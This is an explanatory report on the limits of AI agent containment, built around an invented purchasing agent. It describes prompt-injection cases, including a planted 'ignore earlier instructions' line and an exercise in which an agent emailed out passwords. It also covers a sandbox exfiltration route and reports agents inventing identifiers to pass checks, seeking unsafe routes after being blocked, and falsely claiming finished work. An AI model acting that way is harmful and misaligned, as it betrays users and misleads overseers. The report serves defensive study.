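# What agent containment does not cover: output quality, code security, intrusion detection and trust between agents

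## What it means to contain an AI agent

An AI agent is a large language model that a program runs in a loop and connects to tools, so that the text the model produces causes actions. For example, a chatbot can write that an invoice is overdue, while an agent built on the same model can open the invoice, look up the supplier's address and send the reminder. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services* similarly describes agents that rely on language models to reason, plan, decide and act on their own.

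An AI agent needs access to files, accounts and usually a network, and that access makes its mistakes more damaging. Developers can limit the damage by supervising the agent, typically by having a person approve each action before it happens. They can also contain it by letting it work unattended inside boundaries that other software enforces. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes using sandboxes, virtual machines and controls on outgoing network traffic for this purpose in its May 2026 post *How we contain Claude across products*.

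### From approval prompts to hard limits

Anthropic first relied on users to supervise Claude Code, its coding agent, which asked for permission before every file change, shell command and network connection. Usage records showed that users approved about 93% of these prompts, and Anthropic found that the more prompts users saw, the less attention they paid to each one. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that running the agent's commands inside a sandbox cut the number of prompts by 84% in the company's internal use, so other firms may see a different number. The approval rate has since risen to 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

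A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless. An experiment in the same 2026 post gives stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt changed to a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers refused it. A classifier, a separate model that sorts commands into safe and risky, blocked the command in 937 of the same 1,053 cases.

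Recall is the share of real problems that a detector finds. The testers' recall was 13.6% and the classifier's was 89%. Precision is the share of a detector's alarms that are real problems. The experiment couldn't measure precision because every planted command was dangerous, but Anthropic reported in May that the classifier also blocks roughly 0.4% of harmless commands. At that rate, if ten of 10,000 commands were dangerous, the classifier would catch about nine of them and block about 40 harmless ones, for a precision of about 18% (9 of 49). A detector can have high recall and low precision when the problems it looks for are rare.

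The human result needs some discounting because the company was testing its own product, and the testers worked in a test environment on code that wasn't theirs, which probably made them laxer than an engineer guarding a live database. Those caveats don't as easily explain why testers became laxer within sessions. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% once they had seen fifty or more prompts.

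### One tool call, step by step

In an invented but ordinary case, a manufacturer gives its purchasing department an agent with four jobs. The agent reads mail from suppliers and answers buyers' questions about prices and delivery dates. It writes a script that imports suppliers' price lists into the company's database. It receives order notices over HTTP, the protocol of the web, at an address that suppliers' systems can reach. It also negotiates with an agent that one of the suppliers runs.

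Suppose a buyer asks what a certain bearing costs today, and the answer is in a price list on the supplier's website. The model cannot fetch the list. It produces a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and supplies its arguments, in this case a download tool and the address of the list. At this point, nothing has been downloaded.

Many agents write such calls in the format of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools and data. The project's July release post (Model Context Protocol, 2026) shows a sample call, a web request with the method `tools/call`, the tool name `search` and a single argument, the query "otters". The new version of the protocol also puts the tool's name in a header, so a checkpoint on the network can refuse the call without reading the body of the request.

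The program that runs the loop now passes the call to a policy engine, software that checks each proposed action against written rules and then allows it, denies it or asks a person. GitLab's *Agent tool governance* gives administrators the same three options for each tool: Always Allow, Always Ask and Always Deny. The check takes under a tenth of a millisecond, according to Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit*, the April 2026 announcement of a free package of such controls. For the purchasing agent, the rules might permit downloads from suppliers' sites, forbid deleting mail and send any order above €10,000 to a buyer for approval.

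Somebody has to write these rules. In GitLab's system, a tool without a rule defaults to Always Allow. Microsoft's engine likewise allows every action if no policy is loaded. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* gives the example of a developer who forgets the policy files and still sees "governed" on the dashboard. However, both products block the agent's action if the check itself fails.

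If the rules allow the call, it runs in a sandbox, which is an isolated process, container or virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system). Claude Code's sandbox, as Anthropic describes it, lets commands change files only in the current working folder and gives them no direct internet access. Their traffic goes to a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox, which checks each destination against the egress allowlist. "Egress" means outgoing traffic, and the allowlist contains the outside destinations that the agent may contact. The supplier's site is on the list, so the download goes ahead. Each limit is weak without the other. An agent with unrestricted network access could send the company's keys to a stranger, and one with unrestricted access to the file system could tamper with files to escape the sandbox and regain network access.

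The sandbox can restrict what a program does after the policy engine has allowed it to run. When the agent proposes to run the price-import script, for example, the engine can examine the command and its arguments, but it can't monitor what the script does once it is running or what other programs it starts. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* (January 2026) gives this as the reason for setting limits in the operating system, where they apply to every process however it started. The company's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their flaws, published the guidance and notes in it that attackers often use a permitted tool to reach a restricted one.

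Products differ in how much of the agent they put inside the sandbox. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* applies file and network isolation to agents that run on remote machines, using Anthropic's open-source software. Anthropic cautions that in Claude Code's simplest setup, the sandbox contains only shell commands, while the file tools, MCP servers and any hooks (scripts that run automatically at set points) still run on the user's machine.

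In the last step, the downloaded list goes into the model's context, the text it uses to produce its next output, and the loop repeats until the model produces an answer for the buyer. In Claude Code and its office counterpart, Claude Cowork, a proxy can inspect what a tool returns before the model receives it. But no component on the route checks whether the price in the answer matches the one in the list, or whether the listed price matches what the supplier will charge.

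### Text that acts as an instruction

Prompt injection, one of the main attacks on agents, also enters through the return path. It is text in an agent's input that the agent wrongly treats as instructions. The Record, a news site, gives the example of a job applicant who uses a hidden line in a CV to tell the screening system to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the candidate. A supplier's email could likewise contain an instruction to the purchasing agent, in white letters on a white background, to forward last year's contracts.

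*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attributes the weakness to language models having no built-in separation between instructions and data. Developers can train a model to prioritize real instructions, or mark which parts of its input are data, but these measures don't build the separation into the model itself. The centre therefore recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a system that an outsider can trick into using its powers.

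Training has made the confusion much rarer. Anthropic reported that, on a public test of prompt injection, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt, and 5 or 6% of the time when attackers could adapt over a hundred tries. But in an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt that read like routine set-up steps, one of which was to read a file of cloud passwords and send its contents to an outside address. The employee ran it, and Claude sent the passwords in 24 of 25 repetitions.

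The instruction had come from the user, so the model's internal defences had nothing unusual to detect. A network rule that blocked the upload or a limit on file access that kept the passwords out of reach would have worked. This is the strongest argument for containment in the company's account, because neither barrier depends on a person or a model noticing the trick.

### What the purchasing agent's limits leave open

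The same barriers protect the manufacturer. If the hidden line in the supplier's email leads the agent to try to send off the contracts, the proxy blocks the connection because the destination isn't on the allowlist. Now suppose the email has no hidden line and quotes €4.70 for a bearing, but the agent tells the buyer €4.10. The agent has stayed within its limits on which files it can open and whom it can contact, and the barriers don't check whether its answer is right.

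The sandbox helps most during testing of the import script, when a bug that deletes files can delete only those in the working folder. But the company will eventually run the script against the real database, with its real passwords. If the script pastes suppliers' text straight into database commands, a malicious price list can rewrite records months after the agent finished the job. Someone therefore still has to check whether the code is secure.

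An egress allowlist restricts outgoing traffic, but order notices come in from suppliers and anyone else who finds the address. If an intruder takes over the program that receives the notices, the sandbox helps considerably by limiting where the intruder can go next. But it doesn't detect attacks on the endpoint or identify the attacker, and a virtual machine can even hide the agent from the company's own security software.

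In the negotiation the policy engine can cap the quantity and the price and hold large contracts for a human signature. Then the supplier's agent writes that only 200 units are left and that the price goes up at midnight. That message breaks no rule and runs no code. The manufacturer would like to know whether it can believe the other agent, and a cap on spending only limits how much it loses by guessing wrong. (A rule could reject any price far from last month's, but a plausible price can be false, and a permitted action can be a mistake.)

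### Where three builders draw the line

Builders of these controls are fairly open about such gaps, though the gaps vary between builders. NVIDIA calls three controls mandatory for coding agents: limits on outgoing connections, a block on writing files outside the working folder, and a block on any change to the agent's own configuration files. A short note classes the risks of inaccurate or manipulated output as "user-level responsibilities", which would make the buyer responsible for the wrong bearing price.

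Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit has a wider scope. It governs tool calls, access to resources and messages between agents, and it includes an identity system in which agents sign their messages cryptographically and carry a trust score from 0 to 1,000. An MCP call to the company database and a message to the supplier's agent would both pass through it. Microsoft states that the toolkit does not detect hallucinations, false or unsupported statements that a model presents as fact, in the content an agent passes to a permitted tool. It leaves that to separate filters on the model's input and output. It also leaves containers and network isolation to the underlying infrastructure, so the toolkit is a policy engine with an identity system and needs a separate sandbox.

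Microsoft makes a broader claim in the launch announcement, where it says the toolkit addresses all ten risks on a list for agents from OWASP, an organisation that catalogues software risks. The first risk is the hijacking of an agent's goal, for which Microsoft offers an intent classifier. On the limitations page, however, Microsoft acknowledges that the toolkit doesn't detect indirect prompt injection that corrupts an agent's reasoning, which is a common way to hijack a goal. Both statements can be true if "address" means blocking some of the actions that follow from a hijacking. The limitations page is the safer guide for buyers, who might otherwise expect the toolkit to detect the hijacking itself.

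Anthropic describes containment as "only one part of the security picture" and refers readers to other sources for governance and monitoring. One of these is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. It also advises organisations to consider whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all. Anthropic groups the risks to agents into misuse by the user, misbehaviour by the model and attack from outside. An honest mistake by the model in response to a legitimate request doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. That is reasonable in an essay about security, but a reader could follow all of its advice and still have an agent that orders bearings at the wrong price.

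One supplier of controls thus includes identity checks between agents, while another leaves them to outside standards, so a firm that buys "agent security" may or may not get them. The rest of this report uses a narrower and more useful term, containment, to mean limits on what an agent can reach or do that a sandbox, network rules and a policy engine enforce from outside the model. Identity checks between agents are not containment in this sense, even when they ship in the same package. Neither is Claude Code's classifier, which uses a second model's judgement where a policy engine would apply a written rule. The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands.

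## Why an allowed action can still be the wrong one

The wrong bearing price, the unsafe import script and the doubtful message from the supplier's agent all get past the manufacturer's controls for the same reason. An enforcement mechanism, such as a policy engine or a network proxy, applies rules to the actions it observes. Without more information, it can't determine whether an answer is true, code is secure or another agent is honest, because these depend partly on facts that are in neither the rules nor the observed actions.

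A policy engine gives the same verdict whenever it receives the same inputs. Suppose the supplier's agent writes that 200 units are left. Whether the warehouse holds 200 or 2,000, the message, the proposed order and the rules are the same, so an engine that allows the order when the claim is honest also allows it when the claim is a lie. More careful rules can't separate the two cases, because the engine never receives the information that distinguishes them.

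### What an enforcement mechanism has to go on

The idea that such a mechanism works only from observed actions and rules is older than AI agents. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force, described the reference monitor. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, where a hostile user could write programs to get at other people's data. A reference monitor checks every attempt to reach data, a program or a device against a list of what the user may do. The list can be a table with users and programs in the rows, files and devices in the columns, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells.

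Anderson set three requirements for a reference monitor: nobody can tamper with it, every access goes through it, and it is small enough for people to analyse and test completely. One operating system of the time had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to meet the size requirement. None of the requirements concerns whether the data are correct. The study also lists tasks that the monitor leaves to other measures, including verifying users' identities and protecting communication lines. A policy engine that checks each tool call against a set of rules has much the same design.

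Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) studies mechanisms of this kind, which follow the steps of a running program and stop it if the next step would break the policy. They have no information about what the program will do later or would have done in other circumstances. The paper shows that they can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing never happens. A breach of such a rule must be visible in a single run after a finite number of steps, and nothing later can undo it. "Never delete mail" is a safety property, but "every paid order eventually arrives" isn't, because an order that hasn't arrived yet could still come tomorrow.

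This result doesn't by itself rule out enforcing truthfulness, because "Never quote a false price" has the form of a safety property. A false quote happens at a definite step, and a later correction doesn't erase it. But Schneider's mechanism needs a test it can compute from the step itself, and it can't tell from the quoted number alone whether the price is false. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) makes this dependence explicit for agents that use tools. A gate that checks each call in advance, and never interferes with an agent that follows the policy, can enforce exactly the safety properties that its rules can express using the facts supplied to it. One example in the preprint is a ban on emailing personal data to anyone outside an approved list. A lookup settles whether the recipient is on the list, but a fallible judge has to decide whether the text contains personal data.

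Code is a partial exception, since a policy engine may receive the full text of a script the agent tries to save. Whether the script is secure still depends on what input it will handle and what it is supposed to protect. No general procedure can answer every question about what a program will do, even given the program's full text.

Code can pass unusually strict checks before it runs and still produce a wrong answer. In *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a compiler checked each piece of code an agent wrote before it ran, including which tools and data the code could use. On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of hard research questions, the compiler rejected 8.6% of the pieces, and the agent answered 27.1% of the questions correctly. On a second benchmark, the agent solved 76.0% of 392 tasks, about as many as a baseline agent. The scores depend on the model and the difficulty of the questions,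 so they aren't evidence against the compiler. But rejected code never ran, so any wrong answer that the code produced came from code the compiler had accepted.

### Where the missing fact lies

Microsoft gives an example of two permitted actions that do harm together. If the rules let an agent read a database and post messages in Slack, a workplace chat service, the agent can read the customer list and post it to a public channel. The toolkit checks each call separately and doesn't connect the two.

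The policy engine had the information it needed in this case, because both calls went through it. Schneider's first worked example is almost the same problem, a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The mechanism records only whether the program has read a file yet, and stops the program if it tries to send a message after that. The rule closes the gap, but it would also keep a purchasing agent from answering a buyer after opening a price list. It works only if its author has identified every way of sending a message, which for an agent might include adding a row to a shared spreadsheet.

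Anthropic describes an outside report that files could leave Claude Cowork through an address on the egress allowlist. The address belonged to Anthropic's own service, which Cowork can't work without. The proxy checked the address but not whose account would receive the files, though that information was available. It let the traffic through, and the files ended up in someone else's account. The sandbox had worked as designed. Anthropic now suggests treating an allowlist entry as a grant of every function available at that address, and a large cloud service has a great many.

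The fix gave the proxy information about whose session a request belongs to, and the proxy now rejects requests that don't carry the session's own credentials. The proxy runs inside the virtual machine because that information is available there. On the servers, a request from Cowork looks like one from any other customer.

In another of Microsoft's examples, an agent calls a web service, which returns stale data with the code 200 OK. The toolkit's audit log records that the action was allowed and executed, and extra detail about the call wouldn't reveal the problem. If a supplier forgets to update its price list, the purchasing agent's download produces the same log entry as a download of a current list would. The log is good evidence of what the agent attempted and what the rules permitted, but not of whether the attempt achieved anything. Investigators face a similar problem after an attack.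 According to Anthropic, when hidden instructions have led an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorized call.

### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control is the most systematic attempt to give the mechanism more information for its decisions. It labels data and keeps the labels attached as the data moves. The labels usually record who may read the data (confidentiality) and how far the system trusts its source (integrity). *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes a system that labels messages, tool arguments and tool results, and checks the labels before each tool call.

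This would catch a harder version of the Slack example, in which the agent summarizes a confidential personnel document in a chat. A filter that searches for forbidden phrases could miss the summary, but the summary inherits the document's label however the agent words it. Labels are also less restrictive than a ban on sending anything after reading a file, since the agent could still share public information.

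When data passes through a language model, developers can't trace precisely which parts of the input shaped a given sentence, so the system gives the output the labels of everything that went in. After the agent reads one untrusted email, everything it writes may count as untrusted. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) acknowledges that these labels can quickly become too restrictive. It describes a partial remedy in which one model plans without reading untrusted data and a second model handles that data.

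Labels also miss some leaks. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that may reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. Suppose the user is free on Tuesday and Thursday. The assistant offers Tuesday if Wednesday's appointment is an ordinary meeting, and Thursday if it is a confidential interview. Each message names only a free day and contains no confidential text, but a colleague who knew the pattern could work out from an offer of Thursday that there was an interview.

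An ordinary monitor provably can't catch this. Under the policy, any two runs that match in everything the assistant may reveal must also match in what it actually reveals. A single run always matches itself, so every run complies when taken alone. A monitor that examines one run at a time therefore can't raise any alarm if it must never raise a false one. Schneider had already pointed out that information flow isn't a property of single runs, and that monitors built to prevent it enforce some stricter rule. Here, such a rule might block every message once the assistant has opened the calendar, which would make the assistant bad at scheduling. The alternative is to compare runs, but none of the six guardrail systems that Pandey and colleagues surveyed does so.

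A simpler limit probably causes more trouble for the purchasing agent. An integrity label records only where data came from, and trusted sources make mistakes. If a reliable supplier's price list contains a typo, the error reaches the buyer under a trusted label. The same happens if the model misreads a correct list.

### Rules about sequences and outcomes

A policy engine can also track what the agent has already done. *VIGIL* (2026) extends the reference monitor from single actions to rules about the whole sequence of an agent's tool calls, and Microsoft lists a similar feature as work in progress. In 22 of 60 runs, an agent tested by Pandey and colleagues made disclosures that each passed individually but together exceeded what the user had consented to. Checking only the user's intent made no measurable difference, but a guard that considered the disclosures in combination eliminated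 the failures.

However, someone has to anticipate the dangerous combination of actions. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) includes seven patterns for sequences such as reading a file of secrets, encoding the contents and uploading them. The system gave the right verdict in 96.7% of 630 scenarios, but Yang had patched the rules beforehand and doesn't claim that the scenarios were unseen. The system doesn't check factual accuracy. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) rates runtime monitors as the most practical approach but finds that their guarantees cover only the next step or a short stretch ahead.

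A rule about sequences of actions also can't make an action happen. Schneider observed that once a seller has taken payment, a mechanism can block every action except delivery, but the seller can still do nothing. Ray concludes that for agents, too, no check before an irreversible payment can guarantee that a confirmation follows. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues refine the theory by separating actions that a mechanism can prevent from actions that it can only observe. The manufacturer can, at best, observe a supplier's failure to ship the bearings.

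Checking an action's result still helps. After placing an order, a program can query the database to see whether the order exists with the right part and quantity. Microsoft plans to let users add such checks and to log whether an action succeeded, failed or had an unknown outcome. Programs can also check the current state before an action runs. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) used small Python tests on a call's arguments and the current contents of a database. Blocking bad calls could raise the share of tasks that agents completed, because an unnoticed violation can corrupt records that the rest of the task depends on. These checks work because they use information that the rules alone lacked.

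Checks are only as reliable as the records they use. A check against a supplier's stored price list can detect that an agent quoted €4.10 instead of €4.70, but it can't determine what the supplier will actually charge. An agent can also undermine a check if it supplies the data being checked. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that models have invented user identifiers that got them past authentication checks, and have found other unsafe routes after a guard blocked the direct one.

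### A second model as judge

A second model can assess what an action means, which makes it the most flexible of these additions. It might object to posting a customer list in public even though nobody wrote a rule against it. Anthropic reports that the classifier in Claude Code stops roughly 83% of "overeager" actions by the agent before they run. (Models that judge whether an answer is factually right are a subject for the next section.)

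A judge, like any other mechanism, depends on the information it receives. When Pandey and colleagues showed nine language models the steps of a purpose violation one at a time, the models approved almost all of them and blocked about as many as in a harmless control run. The same models flagged the violation when they received both runs together, so they had missed it earlier because they lacked information, not capability.

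Ray gives a general form of this limit. If a judge is allowed to miss only a given share of violations, it has to block at least a certain share of harmless actions, and the information available to it determines that minimum. Better information can lower the minimum, but combining judges that read the same input can't. The calculation assumes that blocking an action doesn't change what the agent proposes next, so it doesn't hold when a blocked agent looks for another route.

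### How far a better boundary gets

A large experiment suggests roughly how much a firm can gain from policy alone. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) put a proxy between agents and simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, which companies use to manage work. The proxy translates each call into an operation on particular records and fields. It can then refuse the call, hold it for an outside decision, narrow the request, or remove records and fields from the response before the model receives them. The data's owner sets the limits for all agents, and each agent's own policy can only tighten them.

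The experiment had 3,621 trials across 71 tasks and four models. A trial failed if protected data reached the model, a protected value appeared in the answer or a forbidden change went through. Agents with six data-handling rules in their prompts failed in 57.6% of trials, and agents with the same prompts plus the proxy failed in 0.2%. When each group of related tasks counts equally, the reduction is 41.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 27.7 to 54.9. The prompt rules alone cut exact disclosures in answers from 27.5% to 3.7%, but protected data still reached the model in 52.1% of trials, compared with 55.1% without the rules.

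The proxy also reduced the share of requests that agents fulfilled, from 79.1% to 60.9%. Part of the fall was deliberate, since the policy was supposed to refuse or hold 12 of the 71 tasks. The share of trials in which an agent did the permitted work safely rose from 22.0% to 58.9%, as graded by a model. The team works for Redpanda Data, which has a production version of the system. The team chose tasks in which the policy should usually intervene, so the figures don't show how often the proxy would interfere with ordinary work.

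Millstone and colleagues also tried a second model that reviewed the agent's messages in place of the proxy. On the one agent model tested with both, the failure rate was 58.6% with the reviewer and 0.0% with the proxy. By the time the reviewer read a message, the data had already reached the agent or the change had gone through. This is a good reason not to rely on reviewing the final text to stop leaks, but it isn't evidence against judges that act before each call.

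The proxy didn't stop every leak. In four of 1,065 trials, an agent gave out a protected email address it had never received. It had worked out the address from a visible name and the usual address format. In another trial, an agent couldn't read a hidden field but could filter by it, and it learned about the contents by counting the rows each filter returned. Limits on repeated queries might prevent this, though nobody tested them here.

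The proxy also can't correct a mistaken policy or control what the agent writes in its final answer. Hiding records can even cause mistakes, because an agent may assume a filtered view is complete. If the purchasing agent can see only two of five suppliers, it may confidently tell a buyer that the wrong one is cheapest.

### Which gaps need another kind of evidence

A firm can sort its remaining gaps by whether the check, when it runs, has the information needed to tell the right action from the wrong one. It does for the customer list, because the engine has a record of both calls, so a label or a rule about sequences can stop the post. It also does for the approved destination, once the proxy can identify the session, and for a series of small orders that together exceed a budget. The manufacturer can close these gaps with better rules and better inputs to them, though this will also block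 some legitimate work.

The bearing price is different, because someone has to compare the answer with the supplier's list and sometimes with its current terms. Someone has to review the import script's code and test it with hostile input. Signs of an attack on the order address appear in incoming traffic and on the server. The manufacturer needs evidence about the supplier's stock or past honesty to judge the claim about 200 remaining units, and may get neither before midnight.

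The policy engine can still use evidence from other tools. If the supplier's confirmed price is in the database, a one-line rule could hold every order with a different price, but somebody has to obtain the confirmed price first.

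## False and unsupported output

If a purchasing agent quotes €4.10 for a bearing the supplier lists at €4.70, most people would call the answer a hallucination. The word covers several kinds of error that have little in common except that the agent presents them as fact. They need separate treatment because a check that reliably finds one kind can miss another completely.

The simplest kind of false output is a false claim about the world. A buyer asks whether a bearing can run in salt water, and the agent says yes because of something the model learned in training. But the bearing rusts, and nothing the agent opened mentions salt water.

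The €4.10 quote is a claim that its source doesn't support. The agent had the right price list in its context and misread it.

An agent can also invent an argument in a tool call. Suppose the buyer asks about open complaints against a supplier. The search tool needs the supplier's number, which the agent doesn't have, so the model fills in a plausible one. The search finds nothing under that number, and the agent reports that there are no complaints.

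An agent can misreport its own work. For example, it may tell the buyer "the order was sent" when it never called the mail tool, or when the call returned an error.

### Why containment passes all four

The salt-water answer and the wrong price reach the buyer as ordinary text, not as tool calls, so the policy engine has no action to check. The complaints search is a tool call, but it is harmless, the rules allow it, and its number is in the right format.

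When an agent falsely reports that it has sent an email, it may never have called the mail tool, in which case the engine had no call to allow or deny. If the agent did call the tool, allowing the call was correct and the failure came afterwards. *HINTBench* (2026) includes a constructed example of this second case, in which the mail server times out and the agent announces that it has sent the email to everyone.

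*The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes a failure much like the invented number, but in a real system, an agent for analysing manufacturing data built on the open model Qwen3-32B. When asked about quality problems at a bonding station, the agent made up an identifier for the station, got an empty result and reported that the station's quality was excellent. In a controlled test with 72 tool calls, the model fabricated 43% of the identifiers. This rate may not carry over to other systems, because the test used one fairly small model and tools that accepted any text as an argument.

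Software can catch some hallucinated tool calls before they run by comparing each call with the list of real tools and their declared arguments. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) counted 322 hallucinations across ten models, including calls to tools that didn't exist and arguments that no tool accepted. The comparison catches both of these errors, but not what the paper calls borrowed arguments, which look the same as valid ones. Merging several MCP servers into one list of tools led to another 154 hallucinations, some from frontier models that had made none before the merge.

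A supplier number also looks valid if it has the right number of digits. For any number that isn't in the supplier table, the manufacturer could make the search tool return "no such supplier" instead of the empty list it currently returns. The agent could still pick a real number that belongs to the wrong supplier.

### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace false claims to the statistics of training and to how developers grade models. They asked an open model, DeepSeek-V3, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

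The statistical part of the argument concerns a model's initial training on a large body of text. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays don't. Kalai and colleagues compare writing a valid statement with the easier job of sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. They prove that

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and err_iiv ("iiv" stands for "is it valid") is its error rate when its probabilities are used to classify statements as valid or invalid. |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid statements to plausible errors, which is small when a question has one right answer and hundreds of wrong ones. The term δ measures miscalibration, which the paper argues is small after initial training. A model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones will therefore produce false ones.

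A related result gives a minimum error rate for facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after initial training. Prices and part numbers are much like birthdays in this respect. These results hold even if the training text contains no errors.

A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, so later training could in principle teach models to decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that the way benchmarks are graded discourages this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for admitting ignorance. On such a test, a model with even a 5% chance of being right will score higher on average by guessing than by declining.

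Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions and penalize errors to match. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). A model that is right with probability p can then expect

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

points from answering. This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 60% sure expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points and should decline, while one that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 and should answer. (The 2025 text prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

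The manufacturer could choose a threshold the same way. If a wrong price costs nine times as much as a right one saves, the agent should quote a price only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. Otherwise, it should tell the buyer that it couldn't confirm a price.

This only works if the model can tell how likely it is to be right, and Kalai and colleagues leave open whether existing models can. A search tool doesn't remove the incentive to guess either, since a model can still raise its score by guessing when the search turns up nothing useful. *Nature* has since published a version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). The argument explains why guessing raises scores under current grading, but it doesn't show how much hallucination would fall if the grading changed.

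### How often current models do it

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* tests factual recall with 6,000 questions from fields such as law, health and engineering. Its index runs from −100 to 100, and a model that gives as many wrong answers as right ones scores 0. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 followed with 43. The best score in the March edition was 33.

Claude Fable 5.1 also had the highest accuracy, with 67% of its answers right. If the index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, as its description suggests, the model answered about 24% of the questions wrongly and gave partial answers or refusals to about 9%. When it didn't answer correctly, it would therefore have given a wrong answer roughly 73% of the time (24/33), which Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate.

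With a penalty of 3 points per error, the same answers would score 67 − 72 = −5, slightly worse than declining every question. This comparison is a little unfair, because the model might have declined more often under a harsher rule. A low hallucination rate also doesn't make a model useful. MiniCPM5-1B has the lowest rate on the list, 1%, but it is a very small model that probably declines most of the questions.

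These rates are most relevant to questions like the salt-water one, which the agent answers from memory. They give little idea of how often it would misread a price list.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, for false reports of work. The researchers asked agents to review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service, and report how they had done it. Every set fitted in each model's context. A program then checked which files the agent had opened, counting a file if the agent had seen at least one line that appeared in no other file.

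By this lenient standard, agents skipped at least one file in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs the agent claimed to have covered everything, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. The combined share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Grok-4.6 rarely made an explicit false claim, but it didn't mention the gap in 54 of its 100 runs.

Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed them about 1.8 times as often as agents that opened every file. All five tasks were file reviews, though, and an agent that sends a single order has less opportunity to skip part of the job.

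Users report similar behaviour outside the laboratory. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classified users' accounts of failures and found that 679 of them, or 10.3%, involved an agent misrepresenting what it had done. In one, an agent said it had updated 15 files, and the user later found that it hadn't updated one of them. People mostly write about agents when something goes wrong, so the 10.3% is a share of complaints, and the manufacturer can't use it to estimate how often this will happen.

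Some false reports come from the program that runs the agent's loop. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026), models sometimes wrote a tool call and a final answer together. The program accepted the answer and stopped before running the call, so the answer contained the result the model predicted. This accounted for 462 of the 469 wrong runs in which proprietary models made no successful tool call. Developers can fix this by making the program run the tool before accepting an answer.

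### How errors add up over many steps

Small error rates accumulate over the many steps of a purchase. If an order takes 20 steps, from reading the request to filing the confirmation, and each step independently succeeds 99% of the time, the chance that all 20 succeed is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. At 95% per step, it is about 36%.

The usual figure of 82% for a 20-step task, with each step 99% reliable, assumes that errors are independent. They may not be, because an agent that misunderstands a request may get every later step wrong. If all the errors fall in the same 1% of runs, the agent completes 99% of its orders. If no two errors ever occur in the same run, it completes only 80%, because each of the 20 steps spoils a different 1% of the runs. The 82% figure is therefore close to the worst case.

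*Beyond Final Answers* (2026), a study by IBM and Columbia University of agents in industrial maintenance, provides weak evidence that errors cluster. Nearly half of the runs with a hallucination had more than one type. The evidence is weak because long or difficult runs would produce the same pattern even if the errors were unrelated.

Agents can also notice and correct their mistakes. If an agent corrected half of its errors, the reliability of each step would rise to 99.5% and the chance of completing all 20 steps to about 90%. But agents don't seem to recover easily. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) tested agents on web tasks with deliberately added obstacles. On tasks that required backtracking, failed runs were longer than successful ones for five of the six agents that worked from text, by 2.4 steps on average. According to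 the paper, this suggests that the agents tried to recover and couldn't.

Four of those agents declared virtually every altered task finished, but between 54% and 85% of those tasks had failed. Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 declared only about 65% finished, but more than half of those had failed too. The researchers chose obstacles that would trip agents up, so ordinary orders should go better. Still, an agent can't repair an error it hasn't detected, so a check after an important step is more useful than the same check at the end.

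### Comparing an answer with its source

The most direct way to check the €4.10 quote is to compare it with the supplier's list. A checker splits the answer into claims, finds the relevant passage for each and checks whether the passage supports the claim. For a price, a short program can compare the number in the answer with the number in the list. Checking prose usually requires a model.

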